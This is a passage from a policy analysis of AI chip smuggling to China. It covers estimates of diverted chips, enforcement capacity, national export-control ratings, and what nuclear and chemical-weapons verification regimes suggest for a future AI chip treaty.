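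There is also reasonable evidence that governments are trying harder. Taiwan has brought its first known case, Singapore has increased its number of defendants from three to eleven, including companies, and American prosecutors have charged an executive at a major supplier rather than only small traders. It is less clear whether this deters anyone, since Sun is the only defendant in the four main cases known to have admitted guilt, and he won't be sentenced for months.

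Both readings are therefore probably partly right. Enforcement has increased, but a great deal was getting through beforehand. The cases can't show whether the share that gets through is falling. Randomly checking chips that are supposed to be in Malaysia or Indonesia could show this, because it would find missing chips whether or not anyone had informed on the owner. No government appears to have published the results of such a check.

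## How much is diverted, and how national systems are rated

Criminal cases cover only discovered schemes, so researchers estimate the total number of AI chips that reach China illegally by scaling up from indictments, news reports and trade statistics. Other researchers rate whole national export-control systems, mostly with nuclear goods in mind.

### Counting the sellers

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the paper.

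They modelled two routes. In the first, small vendors in China sell chips that shell companies bought abroad. Reporters had found about 70 such vendors and the authors' search suggested a similar number, so they assumed between 38 and 150. They assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, give roughly 117,000 chips a year. The low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Most of that spread comes from the sales per vendor, which few reporters have been able to document.

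In the second route, smugglers run real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia as fronts. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the vendor route at large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that smugglers used both. They left the remaining 5% for the possibility that their whole framework was wrong.

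In October 2023 the same authors estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is 11 times as high, mainly because journalists had since reported much larger deals. They also warn that they probably underestimated how hard smuggling is, because they looked for ways it could succeed.

As a check, the paper includes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, close to the paper's figure of 100,000 chips on offer. But only some sellers on one of the three sites stated their stock, so the calculation assumes that the others had as much. Some listings were probably fake, and large buyers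 negotiate privately, so their purchases would not appear. For these reasons, the search is weak evidence of the market's size, though it is good evidence that the market exists.

### Counting from both ends of the trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate covering two years, puts the total computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 on 8-bit operations, so a B200 counts as more than two. The median estimate for the actual number of chips is 466,000.

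Epoch AI, a research institute, combined two estimates of how many chips are diverted. For the first, its researchers counted chips at the point where they leave lawful trade. They listed a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to allow for undiscovered schemes.

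The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a median of 25%. (A footnote gives the upper limit as 60%.) It based this range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% implies 2 million. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot confidently choose between such rates with the available evidence.

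Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the list, the Super Micro indictment with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from a gap in the records. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. If they were not diverted, the list would shrink by about 40%.

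The second estimate starts from the Chinese market. Like Grunewald and Fist, Epoch's researchers multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, and they added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

The two estimates are close but not fully independent, because some news reports contributed to both and both may include some of the same chips. The researchers combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrowed the range and gave a lower limit of 290,000, higher than that of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging has this effect when errors tend to cancel out. If the same mistaken report raised both estimates, the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

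Agreement with other researchers is also weaker support than it looks. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated China's smuggled computing power at 452,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. He projected the CNAS estimate for 2024 forward, and Epoch's second method also draws on the CNAS model. An error in the original vendor figures would therefore affect all three estimates.

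### Trade records and electricity

Customs statistics offer a way to check without counting vendors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison, which found that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia.

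The gap is US$3.2 billion. At the average price in the Super Micro case, where US$2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, that would buy about 180,000. The conversion is rough because the customs category also includes ordinary servers. Legal trade may also explain part of the gap, since two customs services can attribute goods that pass through a third port to different countries. Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling. The method is still useful to a third state without inspectors or access to licensing files, because it requires only published trade figures.

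A much higher estimate appeared in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' own rated power, it corresponds to about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s.

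Those totals equal about 2.1 million or 3.4 million H100-equivalents, both above the top of Epoch's range. The larger figure also exceeds ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million for all of China's computing power. Part of the difference could come from smuggling in 2026, which the older estimates do not cover. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips would be lower. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the disagreement is real without the firm's counts.

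C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only US$13.4 million, about 0.5% of the sales in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Such purchases were still appearing in public records in November 2026, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. These records can show that a particular institution bought restricted chips, but they cover too little of the trade to measure its size.

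### From a number to a share

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) treats 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the world total, which makes that total about 20 million and 660,000 about 3% of it. Epoch's smuggling report implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025, and 660,000 is equal to more than half of that.

For host-state licensing, the most relevant comparison is with chips that exporters declared for countries other than the United States and China. In Epoch's import data, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The remaining 18% would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips to these gives roughly the total that exporters originally declared for those countries.

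| Smuggled computing power as a share of | Low: 290,000 | Median: 660,000 | High: 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world total | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Exports declared for countries other than the US and China | 7% | 15% | 31% |
| China's total, including smuggled chips | 19% | 35% | 57% |

The estimate in the middle row is the least certain because it applies import shares from late 2026 to a world total from the end of 2025. It also assumes that every smuggled chip was first declared for a third country, although some left from American warehouses instead. Even so, it suggests that diversion is a much larger problem for the countries that host or ship the chips than the world share implies.

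By April 2025 China had lawfully imported H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Chips smuggled through 2025 had between 1.3 and 7.3 times that computing power, with a median estimate of three times.

Randomly checking a few hundred chips could considerably narrow the published range, which still spans a factor of more than five. If inspectors had a complete register of exports declared for third countries, drew 300 chips from it and could reach every site, they would expect to find about 22 missing if the low estimate is right, 46 if the median is and 92 if the high one is (treating each H100-equivalent as one chip). These results are far enough apart to distinguish the three estimates.

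The legal trade has since grown. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is almost twice Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in the previous two years. But the approved chips may not all have been delivered, and the total does not show how powerful they were. Outsiders know the number because a congressional committee released the licensing data.

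These approvals will make later smuggling estimates harder to interpret. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to smuggle H100s, though it may still want B300s. Smuggling could therefore fall in 2026 even if enforcement does not improve.

### BIS's budget and staff

In 2024, BIS had US$55 million to enforce all its export controls. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about US$140 million in profit. They calculate that chip smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on evasion as BIS could spend on enforcing the chip controls. That ratio depends on their estimate of smuggling volume, so it is just as uncertain.

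BIS's funding has increased since then. Its total budget was US$191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and the White House had asked for US$313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The bureau received an increase of US$44 million for enforcement and protecting sensitive technologies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It has requested another US$215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. The earlier budget and these two increases add up to US$450 million, the total request that Avellar and Grunewald give. They think even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its work.

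In mid-2025 BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them handled investigations, inspections and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If that officer had done nothing except visit two data centres a week, the region would have had about 100 visits a year. In May 2024 BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. It began hiring more agents and overseas officers after the 2026 increase.

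Extra officers would help only where they have access. Chinese law and a US agreement with China reportedly limit BIS's investigations there, so officers mostly have to check whether chips are still in the countries where they are supposed to be.

BIS's yearly figures on end-use checks are hard to interpret. Officers normally visit buyers because of a suspicion or a licence condition, so the share of visited buyers who fail is not the share of all buyers who cheat. A low failure rate can mean that buyers are honest or that cheating is easy to hide during a visit. A total for all controlled goods also combines checks on AI servers with checks on machine tools and laboratory equipment.

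Penalties are an even poorer measure of chip enforcement. In July 2025 the design-software company Cadence agreed to penalties and forfeitures of US$140 million over dealings that involved a Chinese military university. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about US$252 million, more than BIS's 2025 budget, in a case about chipmaking machines. In June 2026 BIS fined Bosch about US$36 million over sensors and software for Huawei. None of these cases concerned the diversion of AI chips from a data centre or a reseller. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions to the Entity List in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, so different measures of BIS's activity can move in opposite directions.

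BIS may also have used its powers too cautiously. It can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee urged it to charge companies with "knowing" violations if they ignore strong signs of diversion and violations follow. A larger budget would not change this caution, because BIS decides how readily to bring such cases.

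Staff numbers would also be a poor guide to a host government's capacity, because officers need to know who imported the chips to tell which companies to visit. An assessor comparing Malaysia or Singapore with the United States would need to know what information each country's officers receive as well as how many officers it has.

### The Peddling Peril Index

The most ambitious attempt to rate national systems is *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit that works mainly against the spread of nuclear weapons. The index ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities on their controls over sensitive trade, using 104 indicators in five areas, with a maximum of 1,300 points. The table gives the share of available points that all 200 earned together.

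| Area | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
| International commitment | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect sensitive trade | 54% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 42% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 30% |

Proliferation financing means paying for trade that helps a state or group build weapons of mass destruction. Proliferation financing and enforcement carry the most weight in the total score. Countries did worst in these two areas, so the average total of 579 points is only 45% of the maximum, while the simple average of the five percentages is 49%.

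Scores ranged from −188 to 1,083, and some were negative because some indicators deduct points. Only 79 of the 200 earned more than half the available points, and only 76 had export-control laws the researchers considered comprehensive.

Albright and colleagues also divided the 200 into tiers, so that a country with almost nothing sensitive to sell is not compared directly with Germany. Tier One contains countries that could supply a significant part of what someone needs to make or deliver weapons of mass destruction. Tier Two contains countries where smugglers might tranship goods, and Tier Three the rest.

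*The Peddling Peril Index* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper on the previous edition, sets the mark for a leading country at two-thirds of the points in Tier One and half in the other tiers. After what they call an intense debate, the authors decided that reaching that mark does not mean a country's controls are adequate. In 2021, 53 of the 200 reached it, but the authors warned that even those countries might have significant gaps.

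### Applying the index to AI chips

The index was built around nuclear and other weapons-related goods. An export law counts as comprehensive in the index if it covers nuclear items and dual-use items that could help a nuclear programme, so a country can meet that standard without controlling AI chips. The 2023/2024 edition uses information from 2022 and 2023, before Malaysia's permit directive and most of the smuggling that Epoch describes.

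The international commitment area makes it harder to compare states inside and outside treaties, because it rewards a state for its international obligations as well as its conduct. Taiwan cannot join many international bodies because most governments do not recognise it, so it may lose points for a reason unrelated to its customs enforcement. Using the total score to argue that treaty members have better controls is partly circular, since membership itself raises the score.

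Enforcement scores also depend on what is on record, and a short record can mean either weak enforcement or little smuggling. The financing area looks less relevant to chips but still has some use, since Singapore used money-laundering charges to reach companies that bought servers later in the chain. Between 2019 and 2021, 31 countries raised their financing scores by complying better with the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body.

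The average score rose from 546 points in the 2021 edition to 579 in the 2023/2024 edition. The indicators had changed slightly between earlier editions, but the researchers also found a rise from 2019 to 2021 on the more than 80 indicators that stayed the same. Chip smuggling grew too, from reports of tens of chips at a time in 2023 to an estimated 140,000 chips in 2024. These trends are compatible, since controls on nuclear goods may have improved while tighter chip rules made smuggling chips more profitable. However, a higher score cannot be read as a lower rate of diversion.

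An assessor of chip licensing would do better to use the separate scores for monitoring and enforcement than the total. A low score in either area would be a reason to ask for more inspections, whatever treaties the country had joined. A high score would be weaker evidence of effective chip controls, because officers who are good at spotting centrifuge parts may not recognise a controlled server.

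Researchers could also test the index by checking whether countries with low monitoring scores in 2021 became major routes for restricted goods to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They could repeat the test for servers, using gaps in trade records like the one between Malaysia and China. If low scores did not predict larger gaps, the index would do little to help find weak points in the chip trade.

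A common standard would make ratings easier to defend. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso discuss an international standard for export controls, envisioned under a G7 initiative, and ask what minimum controls a country needs if it has nothing sensitive to supply. AI chips complicate the answer, because a country that does not design advanced processors can still become an important source of them if it imports many, as Malaysia does for its data centres.

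### Does membership make controls stronger?

Albright and colleagues report an obvious difference between members and non-members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. They write that the countries and territories outside the group, about three-quarters of the total, often have far weaker export control laws or none. They also find that some members enforce their laws much better than others.

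The difference does not show that membership improves controls. Governments that already want strict controls are more likely to join. Countries with large high-technology industries are also more likely to be invited, and they have more money for customs officers and a stronger reason to hire them.

A simple comparison of members and non-members can make an arrangement look very effective even when joining has no effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 of 200 states are willing to enforce export controls and 160 are not. Whether or not they join, 80% of the willing states and 10% of the unwilling ones enforce well. If 30 willing states and 10 unwilling ones join, 25 of the 40 members (63%) will enforce well, compared with 23 of the 160 non-members (14%).

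A better study would follow the same states before and after they joined and compare them with similar states that stayed out. It could still miss some of the improvement caused by the prospect of membership, because a government may tighten its law before joining in order to qualify. Comparing states that joined with applicants kept waiting for political reasons would help, since both groups wanted to join.

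A fall in sensitive exports is an ambiguous outcome measure, because it may mean that officials refused more licences or only that foreign buyers ordered less. The total score in the Peddling Peril Index would be a bad measure, because it already includes points for international commitments. Researchers would have to remove those points first, and preferably add a measure of results, such as gaps in trade records.

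Even a well-designed study of nuclear exports might be weak evidence about AI chips, which the supplier arrangements do not appear to list. The chip prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore are more direct evidence that a government can act without belonging to an arrangement, but two cases are too few to measure the effect of membership.

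## What treaty regimes can check that licensing cannot

Supplier arrangements have no inspectors, so a state that joins one gives outsiders no new evidence about its exports. A treaty with inspectors, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or the Chemical Weapons Convention, could supply much of the missing evidence about AI chips, although trade between countries has proved hard to check even with inspectors.

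### How nuclear safeguards work

The NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each of these states gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of the material and the facilities that hold it, and reports any changes. The operator of each facility keeps accounts, adding what arrives to the opening stock and subtracting what leaves. About once a year the operator measures what is actually there, and IAEA inspectors check the measurements. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

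Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should then have 530 kg. If the operator measures only 527 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so 3 kg matters. But plutonium in pipes and tanks is hard to measure. If the standard error of the whole calculation is 2 kg, it would show a surplus or shortfall of at least 3 kg about 13% of the time even if no plutonium is missing.

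AI chips would be easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are discrete objects with serial numbers and an honest count should match the records exactly. But there is no legal duty to keep those records. Malaysia cannot check the chips in its data centres this way because it has no list of the chips that arrived, and no other state has a right to demand one. A safeguards agreement requires a state to keep such records and gives inspectors the right to examine them.

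If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. Inspectors' samples had indicated that North Korea separated plutonium more often than it declared, and it refused them access to two further sites. The Council did not stop the programme, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In a dispute over AI chips, the United States and China could each veto any action by the Council.

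The NPT also does not require safeguards in the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China. These five states allow inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI treaty on this model would exempt the two countries with the most computing power.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s, inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium for weapons, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors regularly visited. They checked only the buildings Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered the programme within months.

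Export licensing had also failed. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad, and British officials licensed the firm Matrix Churchill to sell it machine tools that could make weapons parts. Nobody compared the licences that supplier governments had issued with what inspectors could see in Iraq.

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state may choose to accept. A state that accepts it must also report activities such as making enrichment equipment, even if no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of uranium or plutonium. The state reports its exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them.

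A chip treaty would need a similar right to visit undeclared sites. Without it, inspectors could count every chip in every declared data centre and still miss a warehouse full of smuggled servers. But inspectors would have less evidence to guide them, because chips do not leave particles behind. A large hidden data centre uses a lot of electricity, which might reveal it, but a smaller one could pass for an ordinary factory.

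### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. Members declare the plants that handle these chemicals and thousands of other chemical plants that could switch to making them.

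The OPCW (2025) reports that in 2024 its inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection. They went to 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities but to only 137 of the 4,441 general plants. At that rate, they would visit the average general plant once every 32 years. Eleven of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in the declarations. Three teams arrived at plants that were listed only because of mistakes in the declarations.

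These visits took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 people each spending 200 days a year on site. An inspectorate for AI data centres might therefore need few inspectors, although this figure leaves out travel, laboratories and office staff.

For more serious suspicions, the convention allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any other member. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. This is much stronger than anything in export licensing, where a supplier state needs the host's consent to inspect. But according to an OPCW background paper, no member had used this right by October 2019, and the OPCW received no requests in 2024 either.

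A government that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another state openly, and may have to reveal how it learned of the suspicious site. If inspectors find nothing, the government looks foolish for having accused a state that now appears innocent. OPCW staff cannot spare governments this risk by acting alone. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that the secretariat cannot itself start an investigation into alleged use of chemical weapons.

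### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile of chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of the entire declared stockpile by January 2016. But the declaration was incomplete. The OPCW raised 26 issues about it and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and activities with six more chemical agents. A joint inquiry by the OPCW and the UN also held the government responsible for four chemical attacks that took place after Syria joined.

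Inspectors from the OPCW had enough access in Syria to show that the government's chemical weapons declaration was false, but they could not make the government give a true one. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) said it had spent more than 11 years trying to clarify the declaration, which was neither accurate nor complete. It was still working to verify the declaration in May (OPCW, 2026), although the government's fall in December 2024 had opened the way to better access.

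### Matching one country's exports with another's imports

The convention also has a procedure for checking trade, which is closer to what AI-chip licensing needs. Under the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), each member adds up its annual imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical by country. It leaves out quantities below a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and between 1 kg and 1 tonne for Schedule 2. The secretariat then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

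Suppose state A declares that it exported 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to state B last year, and B declares that it imported 60 tonnes from A. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretariat subtracts one figure from the other. The difference of 40 tonnes is above the 30-tonne threshold, so it counts as a "transfer discrepancy". If B had declared 75 tonnes, the difference would be only 25 and the secretariat would take no action.
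2. The secretariat writes to both states. It gives the discrepancy a code, so that officials can discuss it without revealing classified trade figures.
3. Each state checks its records with its companies and customs service, and the two consult each other.
4. Each state returns a form with the cause, the quantity it explains and any corrected figure. The secretariat updates its data.

Members send only totals, with no details of individual shipments or companies, so the secretariat cannot find the missing 40 tonnes itself. Many events could produce the same two figures. The table applies the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* to four of them.

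| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| A shipped 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 60% of the chemical, and declared the whole weight | A corrects its figure to 60, and the gap disappears |
| A shipped 40 of the 100 tonnes in late December, and they reached B in January | Both figures stand, and the secretariat deducts 40 tonnes from the gaps for both years |
| Two companies in B imported 20 tonnes each, but B's law requires reports only from companies that import at least 30 | B explains the cause and does not have to amend its declaration |
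| Someone diverted 40 tonnes to a third country on the way to B | If neither state finds out, both confirm their figures and the gap remains |

The secretariat would send the same first letter in all four cases. Even a resolved discrepancy may not be fully explained. If a late shipment accounts for 15 of the 40 missing tonnes, the remaining 25 are below the threshold and no longer count as a discrepancy, although nobody knows where they went.

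### How often the declarations disagree

Members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals to one another for 2023, of which 807 were above the thresholds. The exporting and importing countries' figures disagreed in 567 of those 807 transfers (70%), involving 89 states.

The rate has hardly changed in a decade. It was 68% for 2014, 69% for 2015 and 67% for 2016, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018). The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives figures for 2019 that work out at 71%. These rates appear to describe the declarations before states have explained or corrected them, so the share that remains unresolved is probably lower.

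Most of the known causes are innocent. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half because their country uses a decimal comma. They list a transit country as the destination. Goods may also enter a free port without the government knowing. National rules differ too. The United Kingdom sets no minimum quantity for these declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), so its total can include small shipments that a trading partner leaves out. To compile its figures, the UK government deals with about 350 organisations a year, any of which can make a mistake.

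The high rate is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but it makes cheating harder to find, because a real diversion looks like any of the hundreds of clerical errors. If 1% of the 567 discrepancies came from diversion, officials would have to explain about 561 innocent ones to isolate the other six.

The OPCW and its members tried to fix the problem in 2008 by agreeing on voluntary definitions of "import" and "export". In 2010 the secretariat began working with the World Customs Organization to give the most traded chemicals their own customs codes, and the first 33 took effect in 2017. AI servers could benefit from their own code too, since Malaysia's tariff codes appear to group them with ordinary computers. But the first chemical codes took seven years, which is a long time in the chip trade, and they have not noticeably reduced the chemical discrepancies.

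### Would chips be easier to match?

Schedule 1 chemicals show that matching can work. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the exporting and importing countries had reported 28 of them. Countries notify the OPCW of each shipment separately, normally at least 30 days in advance, so officials don't have to reconstruct an annual total. There are also very few shipments to track. The 13 in 2016 weighed 28.45 grams altogether.

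Chip exporters and importers could both report each shipment as a list of serial numbers, which would remove several causes of discrepancies between their reports. A server that leaves Taiwan in December and reaches Malaysia in January would have the same serial numbers on both lists, and nobody would have to convert units or estimate the strength of a mixture. This would take much more work than reporting Schedule 1 chemicals, because there are millions of chips, but computers could do most of it.

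Matching export and import records would catch servers that never reach the declared country, but not those that arrive and are then re-exported. In the Super Micro indictment, servers allegedly went to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent them on to China. The American export and Southeast Asian import records could still have matched. To detect the second shipment, officials would have to compare exports to China with China's imports, as Epoch AI did when it found a US$3.2 billion gap in the server trade between Malaysia and China.

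A large gap in the server trade statistics is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of smuggling. Chemical declarations disagree 70% of the time, even though the two governments use agreed forms and have an organisation to help them. Ordinary customs statistics are compiled without either.

### Limits on trade with non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts pressure on non-members by restricting trade with them. It has banned trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals since 29 April 2000, except for products with low concentrations (up to 1% or 10%, depending on the chemical) and consumer goods in retail packaging.

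To export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, members need only an end-use certificate from the receiving government. If the buyer is a trading company, it must name the actual users before the exporting state authorises the transfer. For 2023, seven members declared such exports, covering four chemicals and three non-members. The exporting government keeps the certificates and does not have to send them to the OPCW, so international officials do not routinely check the promises in them. This part of the convention works much like national licensing.

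A ban on selling AI chips to non-members would give countries a strong reason to join a chip treaty, because few can make advanced chips. But Taiwan makes a large share of them and would struggle to join, so copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's restrictions on trade with non-members would cut members off from their main supplier. Negotiators would have to give Taiwan special terms.

### Treaties without inspectors

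Many treaties have no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal measures to check compliance (Thränert and Tucker, *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, 2007). The Soviet Union was a member from the start and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Members spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed.

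The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is closer to chip licensing because it regulates trade in conventional weapons without banning it. Members must have an export-control system, assess the risks of each export and report their exports and imports every year. They may leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of these reports. Researchers can compare the reports that states publish, but the treaty gives nobody the power to inspect a warehouse or a licensing office.

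Treaty membership is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a state's conduct. Some states outside the NPT have accepted inspections at particular sites, so non-membership does not show that a state has gone unchecked. The table compares the four types of regime by the evidence they provide on each of the three questions.

| | Is the law in place? | Do officials decide as the law says? | Do the goods stay with the licensed user? |
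|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Anyone can read published law | The government can review its own files, but outsiders see little | The supplier state can check if the host agrees |
| Supplier arrangement, such as Wassenaar | Members agree on lists, but nobody inspects their laws | Members receive notices of some decisions and cannot test them | No checks |
| Treaty without inspectors, such as the Arms Trade Treaty | Members report on their laws | Annual totals give a few clues | No checks |
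| Treaty with inspectors, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention | Members report on their laws, and officials can query them | Declared trade gives some clues, but inspectors don't normally review licences | Inspectors check declared sites, and may be able to visit others |

Inspectors help most with the third question and much less with the second, because neither the IAEA nor the OPCW normally reviews a government's licence applications to check whether officials approved the right ones. A chip treaty could give inspectors this power, but it would need wording that the older treaties lack.

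### What an AI treaty could add

Even a modest treaty could fill some of the largest gaps in chip licensing. Supplier and host states would both declare each shipment, a secretariat would match the serial numbers, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips. Malaysia would get the import data it has asked Washington for. A worried neighbouring state could receive the inspectors' findings and ask for an investigation.

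Licensing mostly covers who has the chips, but researchers have proposed ways to check what the chips are used for as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices that monitor the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. With these layers, states could check whether a data centre was training a model that a treaty prohibited.

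Several layers are useful because any one of them may fail. If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a violator would escape them all less than 2% of the time. But the layers may not be independent, because a government that controls the building, the network and the staff could interfere with several at once. The real figure would then be higher. Baker and colleagues consider the six layers largely independent, but they acknowledge that many necessary technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing.

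The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. States would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

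Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly 1/47 of the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in a university basement would exceed the draft's limit. A low threshold makes it harder to hide enough chips to train a powerful model, but it gives inspectors many more places to find. The draft needs such strict checks because it would stop some AI development everywhere, whereas licensing only tries to keep certain chips away from certain users.

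### Slow negotiations and fast chips

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before finishing it in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. A chip treaty that began talks in 2027 and kept to that timetable would take effect in the early 2040s. The NPT took only about three years to negotiate in the 1960s, but its negotiators left the details of its safeguards for later, and a chip treaty would consist mostly of such details.

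Governments would also have to want the treaty. Thränert and Tucker explain that the United States and Russia had both lost interest in large stockpiles of chemical weapons by the early 1990s. The end of the Cold War and the threat of chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War then gave the talks new momentum. The United States and China both want more AI chips, so they have much less reason to accept limits than the chemical powers had.

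Chips also change faster than treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its members first amended its list of chemicals in 2019. The United States has made at least five major changes to its chip rules since October 2022. Over roughly the same period, the TPP of Nvidia's leading chips more than tripled. A treaty that named particular chips would soon be out of date, so a chip treaty would have to let a technical committee update its thresholds without a new round of ratification.

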